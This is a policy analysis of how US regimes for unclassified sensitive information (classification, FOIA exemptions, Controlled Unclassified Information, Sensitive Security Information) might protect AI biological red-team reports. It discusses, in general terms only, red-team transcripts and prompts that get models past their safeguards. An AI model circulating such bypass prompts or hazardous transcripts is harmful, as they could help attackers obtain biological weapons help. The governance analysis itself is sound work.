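# US sensitive-but-unclassified information regimes as precedents for protecting AI biological risk reports

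## What AI biological red-team reports contain and how unclassified information is protected

Sensitive but unclassified information is material that the US government restricts but has not classified as a national security secret. Typical examples are airport screening procedures and the security plans of chemical plants. Congress and federal agencies have written several sets of rules, called regimes, for such material. Four of them might serve as precedents for protecting a newer kind of document, a report in which an AI developer or an outside tester tells the government that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

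In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. A red-team report is their written account, and a finding is any single result in it, from an overall risk rating to the transcript of one hazardous answer. Developers usually combine red-teaming with other tests. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues also list automated tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, and "human uplift studies" in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. Uplift studies are randomized trials in which some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without one. A document that reaches the government may well contain all these kinds of results.

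### The layers of a report

Anthropic described its biological testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 in the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model), published in September 2026. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defense mostly worked with a version of the model that lacked its usual safeguards. They used it to develop catastrophic scenarios and scored the results on two scales. Uplift ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could supply). Feasibility ran from 0 (critical gaps at several steps) to 3 (a credible path that a motivated expert could follow without significant changes). The biologists gave a median uplift score of 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the scarce specialists needed for a novel weapon.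 As a precaution, it still treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training work towards known weapons.

The card reports the red-teaming scores, scales and overall judgment but leaves out the scenarios. A complete report would include all of these, and some parts could do much more harm than others. The risk rating and scores would be of little use to an attacker. The methods (who the testers were, what they tried and how hard they pushed) would be slightly more useful. A threat model is more dangerous because it describes how a particular kind of attacker would use the AI system and where the help would matter most. Transcripts of dangerous answers, and the prompts that got past the model's safeguards, are more dangerous still because an attacker could use them as they are.

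Even the less sensitive parts of these reports carry some risk. Biosecurity specialists distinguish an information hazard, where the content itself helps someone do harm, from an attention hazard, where publication merely alerts people to a possibility. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is an example of an attention hazard. Its main finding was that language models can bring people with limited bioscience training to expert level or above on the tasks tested, and the paper acknowledges that reporting this might attract misuse. It presents the results anyway, in aggregate and without operational detail, on the ground that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people trying to govern it.

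The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, has made the most developed attempt to sort these layers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) assigns eighteen kinds of information to three tiers. Under its precautionary rule, information should be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it will not create either sort of hazard.

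| Tier | Who receives it | What normally stays there | What may move, depending on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of methods, testers' backgrounds, methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations | Names of the models, sample tasks, method of analysis, headline findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | In-depth methods | Fully specified threat models, detailed interpretation of results, techniques used to enhance the model |
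| 3. Private | The developer, the evaluator and others who need the information for a decision, including national security bodies | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities of a model |

The table has no separate row for raw transcripts. A transcript of a harmless exchange could be published as a sample task, with any virus names redacted. A transcript that showed how to extract dangerous instructions from a particular model would count as a specific vulnerability and would therefore be kept private.

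Eight of the eighteen items can change tier because their hazard depends on the test results. The name of the tested model is harmless if the model performed poorly, but if it gave dangerous answers freely, an attacker who learns the name knows which model to use. The Frontier Model Forum would also allow wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months. When a developer reports that a model lacks some dangerous capability, some experts want more disclosure than usual, partly because there is less to hide and partly because outsiders need the detail to check the claim. Where the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level, so the public learns least about the tests with the most worrying results.

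Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They put 1,010 questions about bacterial threats to an open-source model and had fifteen specialists rate the answers. They withheld the model's name because it refused so rarely that publicizing it might be an information hazard. The Forum's guidance favors naming a model that is already public, because this gives outside security experts a chance to reduce the risk. Both positions seem reasonable, which suggests that the tiers will leave much to the judgment of whoever holds the report.

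Developers may also be publishing too little already. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, that many published reports omit basic facts about how the tests worked, so outsiders can neither scrutinize nor repeat them. They cite Volkswagen's emissions tests and Merck's handling of the drug Vioxx as examples of what companies have done with safety evidence that others could not inspect. Red-teaming is even harder for outsiders to check because so much of its evidence is hazardous. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment based on public evidence, found that most of Anthropic's judgment about novel weapons depended on weaknesses the model had shown in red-teaming exercises, whose raw material readers cannot see.

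McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave the sensitive details out of the public version, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Developers have begun to do parts of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists public safety among its grounds for redacting risk reports, commits the company to disclosing that each redaction exists, and provides for outside reviewers who see a nearly complete text and comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes.

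All of these are voluntary practices, though, and they say nothing about what the law allows once a US agency has a copy.

### What classification requires and costs

The best-known legal protection is classification. The rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which provides three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose release could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

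- the official has been given the authority to classify;
- the US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced;
- the information falls into one of eight categories;
- the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The worst biological findings would easily fit the categories for classification, since one of them is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. But a report that a developer wrote for its own purposes and keeps on its own servers does not obviously meet the condition of government ownership or control. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the policy as protecting "government-held" information. Contractors, licensees and grantees who produce something they think needs classifying must protect it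 and send it to the relevant agency, which has thirty days to decide whether to classify it. A developer that volunteers a report is in none of those groups, although the copy it hands over may come under government control.

Other limits in the order make much of a red-team report harder to classify. Officials may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security, and they must leave information unclassified when they significantly doubt the need to classify it. They also may not classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

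Protecting classified information is also expensive. To see it, a person needs a favorable decision on eligibility (commonly called a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that a specific task requires the information. Agencies must also control how people store, copy, send and destroy it, and which computers may process it. In practice this means approved safes or rooms and separate networks, which most AI companies and nearly all university laboratories would have to acquire.

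The larger problem with classifying these reports is probably that fewer people could read them. Most academic virologists and many of the engineers who would have to repair the model have no clearance, and people who are not US citizens generally cannot get one. If an agency classified a finding about a failed safeguard, the developer might need to find cleared staff before anyone could discuss the fix. The executive order on classification lets an agency head share secrets with uncleared people in an emergency that poses an imminent threat to life, but that exception is too narrow for routine testing.

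Classification periods also suit these reports poorly. An official who cannot name an earlier date must normally mark information for declassification after ten years, and may choose up to twenty-five. The Forum's period for a model vulnerability is only twelve months. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction may stay secret for more than twenty-five years, which seems right for some biological content but quite wrong for a loophole that a developer has already closed.

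Parts of a report could still be classified. The order directs officials to put classified information in a separate addendum, where practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document, and a layered report would suit that treatment. Pannu and colleagues also note that an October 2024 memorandum directed the Defense Department to advance classified evaluations of whether AI models could generate or worsen biological threats. But classification makes sense only for the most dangerous layers, so protecting the rest of a report would require some other method.

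### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

An unclassified document may sit unpublished in a federal agency's files for years, but anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without giving a reason. The agency must release it unless an exemption applies. If an exemption covers only part of the document, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the rest.

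FOIA has nine exemptions, of which four matter most here. Exemption 1 protects records that an agency has properly classified, so whether it applies depends on the executive order on classification. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* lists the order's four conditions. Agencies can classify a record after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part and reviews the document individually.

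Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or permits an agency to withhold. That statute must leave the agency no choice about withholding, set particular criteria for it, or name particular types of material to withhold. A general wish for discretion is not enough, and neither is a regulation without such a statute behind it.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency has obtained from someone outside the government. It suits a company's training methods very well but fits biological hazards less well, because it depends on whether information is commercially confidential, regardless of how dangerous it is. A university team that tested somebody else's freely available model might have no commercial secret to protect, even if its transcripts were alarming.

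Exemption 5 covers memoranda within and between agencies, and one of its main uses is to protect drafts, advice and recommendations that come before a decision. An official's memo on how to respond to a red-team report could qualify. The developer's report ordinarily would not, because the developer is not an agency and is giving the government facts about its own product. Agencies often have to release the facts in a memo even when the rest is protected.

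FOIA's exemptions do not fully cover what AI companies redact from their reports. Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) in redacted form, and the opening note lists the sensitive content in the internal version: proprietary information, preliminary analyses, and "information that could enable threat actors". Exemption 4 covers the proprietary material fairly well. Exemption 5 would protect an agency's preliminary analyses, though not usually a company's. No general exemption covers information that could help an attacker. FOIA lets agencies withhold some records whose release could endanger life, but only if they were compiled for law enforcement. Otherwise, an agency that wants to withhold a finding because it is dangerous has to classify it, find a statute that permits withholding under Exemption 3, or rely on the finding also being a commercial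 secret.

### Markings, bans and exemptions

People often call a document "protected" when they mean that it carries a marking, that a law bans its disclosure, or that it is covered by a FOIA exemption. A marking is a label with instructions for handling the document. A legal ban forbids particular people to disclose the contents, usually with a penalty. An exemption lets an agency refuse a FOIA request, but by itself it seldom forbids anything, and the agency may often release exempt material unless another law prevents it.

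Suppose a government tester writes a one-page factual summary of how a freely downloadable model answered some biology questions. The summary contains no trade secrets or classified information.

- **Marking alone.** The tester stamps the page "Sensitive" because that seems prudent. If no law or rule stands behind the stamp, a colleague who passes the page on breaks no legal ban, and a member of the public who requests it should get it.
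- **Ban alone.** The page has no stamp, but the agency has issued a regulation forbidding employees to give such summaries to outsiders. An employee who leaks it can be punished. A FOIA requester can still obtain it, because Exemption 3 requires a statute.
- **Exemption alone.** There is no stamp and no regulation, but the tester has written the page as a draft recommendation on what the agency should do next. The agency may now withhold the advice under Exemption 5, and may equally decide to publish it.

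These differences matter to a developer deciding whether to report a dangerous result. A marking may prompt honest people to handle the report carefully, but an agency can't refuse a records request because of the marking alone. An exemption lets the agency refuse the request but carries no penalty for leaking the report.

### Four regimes and five questions

The regimes combine these protections in different ways. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is the government-wide system for marking and handling unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects. Sensitive Security Information (SSI) covers transport security and is run mainly by the Transportation Security Administration. Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) covers security data about high-risk chemical plants. Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) covers infrastructure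 information that companies voluntarily give the government.

The same five questions apply to each:

1. What does the regime cover, and would a danger that lies in a model's answers count, or only one that lies in a building or a network?
2. Whom does it bind: federal employees alone, or also the company, its contractors and an outsider who receives a leaked copy?
3. Who may see the information, and can a scientist without a clearance be among them?
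4. What penalty follows a wrongful disclosure?
5. When does protection end, given that a software fix may make one finding harmless within weeks while another stays dangerous for decades?

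## Controlled Unclassified Information: the government-wide system

Controlled Unclassified Information is the broadest of the four regimes and now includes the other three. It began as an attempt to eliminate the labels that agencies had invented for themselves. Before 2010, an agency that wanted to limit circulation of an unclassified document would often create its own label, such as "for official use only" or "law enforcement sensitive", and write its own handling instructions. Federal News Network (2015) reported 117 such labels. Many were based on a statute or formal regulation, but many others had no legal basis.

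President Barack Obama ordered agencies to adopt a single system in November 2010. Executive Order 13556, published in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), gives his reasons. An "inefficient, confusing patchwork" of labeling policies had led agencies to mark documents inconsistently, restrict some of them needlessly and obstruct sharing that the law allowed. Agencies often kept these policies out of public view, which made the problems worse. The system was therefore meant from the start both to protect sensitive material consistently and to stop agencies from restricting material that no law protected. The second purpose explains much of what looks odd about CUI as a way to guard dangerous information.

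The order put the National Archives in charge, and the Archives gave the work to its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). Agencies had 180 days to review their labels and propose categories, each with its basis in law, regulation or government-wide policy. They made 2,200 submissions. John Fitzpatrick, who then ran the office, told Federal News Network that some agencies had cited nothing beyond their own directives, and those proposals were left out of the system. The Archives found 314 laws, regulations and government-wide policies that required agencies to protect some kind of information. Patrice McDermott, an open-government advocate, thought agencies had worked to slow the process to keep their old habits. The implementing regulation, ISOO's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), did not take effect until November 2016, six years after the order.

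### How a document becomes CUI

The regulation is Part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) contains the current text. Unclassified information is CUI if the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses it, and if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control it.

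An official with a document that might qualify starts with the CUI registry, a public website where the Archives lists every approved category with its marking and the legal authority behind it. If the document contains information in a listed category, the official marks it and follows the handling rules. If it does not, the official may not impose any special restriction, however sensitive the contents seem. The document gets only the ordinary computer security that federal law requires for all agency data. The agency does not have to publish it, but has no formal way to stop the official's colleagues from passing it on.

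Each category is either Basic or Specified. Information is CUI Basic if the underlying law calls for protection without describing it, and agencies then apply the regulation's standard controls. Information is CUI Specified if the law sets out particular controls, which take priority, with the standard ones filling any gaps. These particular controls may be stricter than the standard ones or just different, so Specified does not mean more secret. SSI, CVI and PCII are all Specified categories.

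The standard controls are light compared with those for classified information. A holder must keep CUI in a place with adequate access controls, make sure that outsiders cannot read it or overhear people discussing it, and keep it under direct control or behind at least one physical barrier outside that place. A locked office would probably be enough. The Postal Service or any commercial courier may carry it. These rules would place little burden on a university laboratory or an AI company.

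Agencies must protect CUI Basic on their own computers to at least the "moderate" level of the federal security standards. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes that level as meant for data whose exposure could have significant consequences but would not cause catastrophic damage. The worst biological findings fit that description poorly, because exposing them could cause catastrophic damage. An agency may set a higher level for its own systems, or agree on one with an outside party, but it can't otherwise require one when it shares CUI Basic.

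Every CUI document carries a banner reading "CUI" or "CONTROLLED" and shows which agency designated it. A Specified category adds a code, so a transport security document reads "CUI//SP-SSI". The regulation encourages officials to mark each paragraph separately but does not require it. Paragraph marking would suit a layered red-team report because the overall risk rating could circulate freely while the transcripts behind it stayed under control. The rules still apply to qualifying information that is unmarked, and the old agency stamps no longer have any effect.

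### Access, duration and penalties

A person may receive CUI if access furthers a "lawful Government purpose", meaning any activity that the US government recognizes as within its own legal authority or that of other bodies, such as state and local police. This test is looser than the need-to-know rule for classified information, under which the default is to withhold. Agencies should share CUI Basic, and encourage others to share it, whenever doing so serves a lawful government purpose and no law or approved restriction forbids it.

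Nobody needs a security clearance to read Controlled Unclassified Information, so an agency could show a transcript to a university virologist on the day it wanted advice, and to the engineers who had to repair the model. This is probably the system's greatest advantage for AI findings, but Representative Darrell Issa pointed out a drawback at a congressional hearing covered by Federal News Network. He complained that people could handle such information without any background check, while agencies withheld it from Congress even under subpoena. He concluded that protecting anything below Secret was "hogwash". Even someone who disagrees with that conclusion might worry about unvetted readers when a document describes help with a biological weapon.

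Before sharing CUI with a company, university or other outsider, an agency should sign a written agreement whenever feasible. The agreement must require the recipient to follow the CUI rules and report any violations. If no agreement is feasible but the agency's mission requires it to share the document, the agency need only tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protection. These agreements matter because Part 2002 does not directly bind anyone outside the executive branch. Someone outside it who finds a leaked CUI Basic document, and has signed no agreement, may use or share it freely unless another law covers its contents.

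An agency can narrow the audience by adding a limited dissemination control, but only from ISOO's approved list. In 2020, for example, the Archives added two controls for lawyers' confidential material. Only the agency that designated the information may apply such a control, and an official who still has significant doubt after consulting the agency's policy should leave it off. An agency also may not write its own extra handling restrictions into an agreement. Officials who wanted a new restriction for biological findings would have to persuade ISOO to create it.

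Protection has no fixed maximum length. Agencies should end it, or "decontrol" the information, as soon as practicable once the reason for it no longer applies, and where feasible they must mark the document with a date or event on which control ends. ISOO (2026) restated this in September as a requirement for all CUI. Any authorized holder must be able to verify the event without special knowledge. The twelve-month period that the Frontier Model Forum suggests for a model vulnerability would work as a date. "When the developer has fixed the problem" would work as an event only if the developer announced the fix in a way every holder could verify. A transcript that remained dangerous for decades could stay controlled for that long if the law behind the category still called for it. Information remains controlled after a leak, and decontrolling it does not by itself authorize publication.

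The regulation also forbids agencies to use the label "to conceal illegality, negligence, ineptitude, or other disreputable circumstances" that would embarrass a person, an agency or one of the government's partners. An official could not lawfully use a CUI mark to hide a warning about a model that they had ignored, or to spare a developer embarrassment over its test results. A holder who thinks a mark is wrong may challenge it, anonymously if they wish, and agencies must ensure that nobody retaliates. An unresolved dispute can go to ISOO and eventually to the president. The weakness is that the people best placed to object already have the document, and they must keep protecting it until the dispute is resolved. An outsider who suspects a cover-up will usually have to make a FOIA request.

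Part 2002 creates no fines or crimes of its own. Agency heads may use their agencies' existing powers to discipline employees who mishandle CUI, and if the law behind a category carries sanctions, those apply. Wrongly marking information as CUI also counts as misuse, though it seems unlikely that many officials worry about this.

### Three limits

An agency can mark information as CUI only if an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy covers that kind of information. A statute can qualify without using the word "protect" if it provides that an agency "may" withhold certain information or that the information "is exempt from" disclosure. An agency's general power to make decisions and assess risks does not qualify. For example, if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, concluded after careful study that certain transcripts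 would help a terrorist, it still could not mark them as CUI without such an authority.

Such a policy does not have to come from Congress. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for General Critical Infrastructure Information lists only one authority, the National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience. The White House could therefore probably provide the basis for a category on AI and biological weapons by issuing a memorandum on that subject. The 2010 order does not allow the Archives to refuse information that meets the legal test.

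That shortcut would run into the second limit, that a CUI mark is not an exemption from FOIA. Under the executive order, designation alone has no bearing on any law that requires or permits disclosure. When someone requests a CUI document, the agency must decide from its contents whether a FOIA exemption applies. If a category rests on a statute that satisfies Exemption 3, that statute protects the document with or without the mark. A category resting only on a presidential memorandum would have no such statute, so an agency could tell its staff to guard a transcript and still have to release it to anyone who requested it, unless another exemption covered its contents. Part 2002 also forbids agencies to cite FOIA as the authority for a CUI control, so they can't rely on the argument that FOIA itself "permits" them to withhold information.

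Under the rules, giving CUI to a FOIA requester does not automatically count as public release, so an agency may have to keep protecting its own copy of a document it has already disclosed.

The third limit concerns the company's own information. The definition of CUI excludes information that an outside body keeps in its own systems, if that information did not come from an agency and no one created or held it for an agency. How this works out depends on who wrote a report, for whom, and which copy is in question:

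- A developer tests its own model and keeps the report on its own servers. The report is not CUI.
- The developer then sends a copy to an agency. The agency's copy can be CUI, if some category covers it. The original remains outside the system, so the developer may publish it, forward it or lose it without breaking a CUI rule.
- An agency hires a firm to test the model. The firm's report is information created for the government, so it can be CUI even while it sits on the firm's computers.
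- An agency writes its own evaluation and shares it with the developer. That copy came from the government, and the developer must protect it as far as its agreement with the agency requires.

The most common kind of biological risk report is one that an AI developer produces for its own purposes. For these reports, CUI could at most cover the government's copy, and the same text could remain unprotected at the company. This is a sensible limit on federal power over private papers, but it means that CUI alone cannot fully protect findings that originate in industry.

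### AI and biological findings in the registry

The National Archives' *CUI Registry* lists 126 categories, from archaeological resources to witness protection, but none is named after artificial intelligence or biological agents. The list does not seem to be growing. According to the registry's change log as of June 2026, the last new category, Operations Security, was added in April 2020, and the last change of any kind was made in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

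Several existing categories come close to fitting. General Critical Infrastructure Information mentions public health, but it concerns systems and assets so vital that their loss could do severe harm. A red-team finding describes a danger to the public, and only on a loose reading does it describe a vital asset. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for Toxic Substances covers health, safety and exposure information about chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act, not information about viruses.

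Information Systems Vulnerability Information looks like a better candidate for the part of a report that describes how a safeguard failed. A prompt that gets a model past its safeguards is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, but whether it legally counts as one depends on whether the authorities behind the category cover a private company's product as well as the government's own networks. Even if they do, the category would be a poorer fit for the biological content the model then produced. General Proprietary Business Information would suit a developer's training methods, and some technical passages might count as Export Controlled.

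An agency could therefore cover parts of a report by matching each part to a category that fits. It would probably fail to cover biological content that is sensitive only because it could help someone do harm. If no category applies to the government tester's one-page summary, the tester cannot stamp it "Sensitive", because agencies may no longer use labels of their own, or "CUI", because the contents do not qualify. The executive order also directs officials to leave information undesignated when they have significant doubt about whether to designate it, so a cautious tester who follows the rules would have to leave the page unmarked.

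### Adoption

Agencies have also been slow to put the system into practice. ISOO tracks 82 agencies, including 15 cabinet departments. In 2020 it told them to issue a CUI policy by the end of that year and to have physical and computer safeguards by the end of 2021. By the end of September 2024, 50% had finished their policy, 51% their physical safeguards and 41% their computer safeguards. For each requirement, about 5% had not complied at all, and the rest were still working on it.

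The agencies most likely to handle biological findings from AI models vary a good deal:

| Agency | CUI policy | Physical safeguards | Computer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (home of CAISI) | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Defense | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Energy | Complete | Complete | Expected January 2027 |
| Homeland Security | Complete | Complete | No date given |
| Health and Human Services | Expected December 2024 | Expected June 2025 | Expected December 2026 |
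| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Expected December 2029 | Complete | Expected December 2029 |

The agencies reported their own progress, as of September 2024. The National Archives, which runs the program, did not expect to finish its own policy until January 2026. An AI biological risk report sent to Commerce would have reached one of the better prepared departments. If Commerce had wanted a second opinion from health officials, it would have sent a copy to a department that had completed none of the three steps.

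ISOO says the delay arose because the pandemic disrupted the drafting of policies and because the National Security Council began to consider revising or replacing the 2010 order in June 2022. Many agencies slowed down or stopped while they waited for new rules, but by the end of 2024 the review had produced none. In September 2026, ISOO withdrew the old deadlines and its notice about the review. It reminded agencies that they must all have a program but set no new deadlines. A companion notice, which ISOO (2026) summarized on its blog, limits agencies to three narrow kinds of waiver: for marking documents that stay inside the agency, for stocks of old documents that stay there, and for urgent circumstances.

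"Complete" may not mean much, either. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, the Pentagon's inspector general found in a 93-page report that the department's handling of CUI was haphazard, inconsistent and ineffective. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the audit because it feared that the Pentagon was using the label to blunt oversight. The findings gave that fear some indirect support, but the inspector general blamed bungling rather than bad faith. For example, the Pentagon and the Archives differed on whether members of the legislative branch count as "federal government officials", although Part 2002 lets agencies share CUI with Congress without a written agreement.

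Nobody seems to have counted how often officials across the government mark too much or too little information as CUI. There is plenty of testimony that marks go missing, and the Senate committee's concern suggests that they also appear where they shouldn't. ISOO's inspectors examined 161 classified documents in the 2024 fiscal year and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, but the same report gives no equivalent figure for CUI.

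Contractors have been the most vocal about confusion over CUI. An industry source told Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, that many companies do not know exactly what CUI is "despite their best efforts", partly because agencies don't always mark it clearly. *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) reports the complaint that contractors still can't tell what they must protect or who is responsible for identifying it. ISOO seems to agree. Its September 2026 notice lists twelve matters on which an agency must guide a prime contractor, beginning with which government-supplied information is CUI and how to recognize CUI that the contractor produces.

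For a firm that tests AI models for the government, the second of those is hard. The dangerous material first appears when the model answers a tester's question, so no agency has marked it, and somebody has to decide immediately what it is. Because CUI has no category for biological findings, even a conscientious agency would struggle to tell the firm what to look for.

### Security on contractors' computers

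Part 2002 distinguishes federal information systems, which an agency runs or has someone run on its behalf, from non-federal systems. An agency may not treat a company's ordinary computers as federal systems. When it shares CUI Basic with a company, it must normally base its security requirements on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 800-171 (NIST SP 800-171), which sets requirements for keeping CUI confidential on non-federal systems. The agency and the company can agree on stricter requirements, and the law behind a CUI Specified category may prescribe its own measures.

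A security standard depends on checks that companies meet it, and the Pentagon has recently stepped back from the more demanding checks. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, outside assessors were to certify contractors' security. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reported on July 13, 2026, that the department would not require third-party certification as planned. It kept the self-assessments, in which a company grades its own security. *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), published the following month by a former chief information officer at the department, argues that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

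I expect the loss of outside checks to matter more than usual for biological findings, because nobody can recall hazardous instructions once they have spread. A company that leaks a parts list can often limit the damage.

 Self-assessment leaves the government relying largely on the company's own account of how well it guards such material.

Civilian agencies have meanwhile been working towards a common contract clause. The June 2026 proposal, part of a wider rewrite of federal contracting rules, would require contractors that handle CUI to meet NIST SP 800-171 and to report unauthorized access within 72 hours of discovering it. The January 2025 draft allowed only 8 hours and also covered suspected incidents. Starks reported on October 7, 2026, that the rule was still pending. Procurement lawyers thought it could become final as early as the end of the year, and probably no later than the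 end of President Trump's term.

Industry groups still dislike parts of it. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days instead of 72 hours. The Chamber of Commerce welcomed the longer window but objected that contractors would still have to report to a different contact at each agency. Lawyers also warned that a company with poor security could face penalties under the False Claims Act, which the government has used more often since 2022 against contractors with weak cybersecurity. Such penalties would give the CUI rules some of the force they otherwise lack.

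A 72-hour reporting deadline is long for a leaked transcript, although with a shorter one, companies might mostly file reports before they knew what had happened. The larger gap is coverage. The rule would bind federal contractors that handle CUI, so a developer that volunteered its own report without a contract would have no duty under the rule to tell anyone that the original had leaked.

### The ChatGPT uploads

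In January 2026, Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026) reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal networks, had put sensitive documents into the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The report relied on four anonymous officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The department blocked ChatGPT for its other employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had asked for special permission soon after arriving in May 2025.

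None of the files was classified. They included contracting documents marked "for official use only", one of the labels that the 2010 order was meant to abolish. Homeland Security had by then reported its CUI policy complete, but the director still had documents with the old label. Under Part 2002 that label has no legal effect, so whether the files were CUI depends on their contents. Some contracting information falls into registry categories, such as Source Selection, but Politico did not report whether these files did.

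Automated sensors on CISA's network detected the uploads. One official said the sensors produced several warnings in the first week of August alone. Senior department officials then reviewed whether the exposure had done any harm, and Gottumukkala met CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel to discuss the incident and the proper handling of such material. Politico could not determine the review's outcome. Under department policy, the possible consequences ranged from retraining or a formal warning to the loss of a security clearance, but Politico reported no penalty.

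CISA disputed parts of this account. Its spokeswoman said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", that his use was short and limited, and that he last used it in mid-July 2025. The officials gave different dates. Still, permission to use a tool does not determine which documents may be entered into it. Text entered into the public version of ChatGPT went to OpenAI, while the department's own chatbot kept such text inside federal networks.

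On March 30, 2026, two months after the story appeared, ISOO (2026) issued guidance on using classified information and CUI with AI systems, acknowledging that agencies often adopt the technology faster than anyone can write rules for it. An official could easily make the same mistake with a red-team report, since someone faced with hundreds of pages of transcripts might want a chatbot to summarize them. CISA detected its director's uploads because the files left through a network it monitored. Whether anyone detected similar uploads by a university adviser or a small testing firm would depend on whether the university or firm had its own sensors.

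## Sensitive Security Information: transport security

Sensitive Security Information (SSI) is backed by a statute that lets the government refuse FOIA requests and by rules that bind airlines, airports and other private companies as well as federal employees. CUI cannot supply either on its own. SSI is also the oldest of the four regimes. Auditors, congressional investigators and the Supreme Court have examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses it, and much of what they found was unfavorable.

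### From hijackings to Part 1520

The regime began as a response to hijacking. In 1970 hijackers blew up four airliners, and the White House responded with air marshals and screening of passengers and their hand luggage. By January 1973 the authorities had also found bombs on three airplanes, and Senator Howard Cannon introduced the bill that became the Air Transportation Security Act of 1974. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), the Act let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibit disclosure of information that would be "detrimental to the safety of persons traveling in air transportation", even where FOIA would otherwise require its release. The information covered by the FAA's first rules, published in 1976, included hijacker profiles, baggage screening procedures and explosive detectors.

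After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, the FAA changed how it warned airlines about threats, and in 1997 it expanded the SSI rules to cover those warnings. It also restricted access to people with a need to know, and protected anything that its administrator determined might reveal a systemic vulnerability in aviation. The FAA argued that sophisticated criminals were collecting apparently minor details to piece together the whole security program. That may well have been true, but the same argument could justify withholding almost any detail.

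Congress created TSA two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and gave it power over security information. TSA took over the FAA's regulations in February 2002 and issued a revised version in May 2004. The regulations are now Part 1520 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The rules on Sensitive Security Information rest on section 114(r) of title 49 of the US Code. It directs the head of TSA to "prescribe regulations prohibiting the disclosure" of information obtained or developed in carrying out security, if he or she decides that disclosure would unjustifiably invade personal privacy, reveal trade secrets or confidential business information, or "be detrimental to the security of transportation". TSA mainly uses the last ground. Congress left it to TSA to decide what was secret, and the agency later lost a Supreme Court case because of that choice.

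### What the rules cover and whom they bind

Part 1520 lists sixteen categories of SSI, including airport and airline security programs, threat information, vulnerability assessments, the technical specifications of screening equipment, and details of air marshals' deployments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programs for Congress. Its 2005 audit, *Transportation Security Administration*, sorts the categories by how much judgment they require. In four, any document of the listed type is automatically SSI. Eleven require someone to analyze the document's contents. The last, a catch-all for "other information", applies only if an office with the proper authority makes a written determination.

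Unlike classified information, SSI usually needs no decision by an official to be protected. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Security Information and Transportation Security* (2004) describes it as "born" protected. If an airport manager writes down the details of a new checkpoint procedure, those details can be SSI immediately, even if nobody has marked the page. This helps when a warning has to reach hundreds of airports in a few hours, but an employee who receives an unmarked message has to guess its status.

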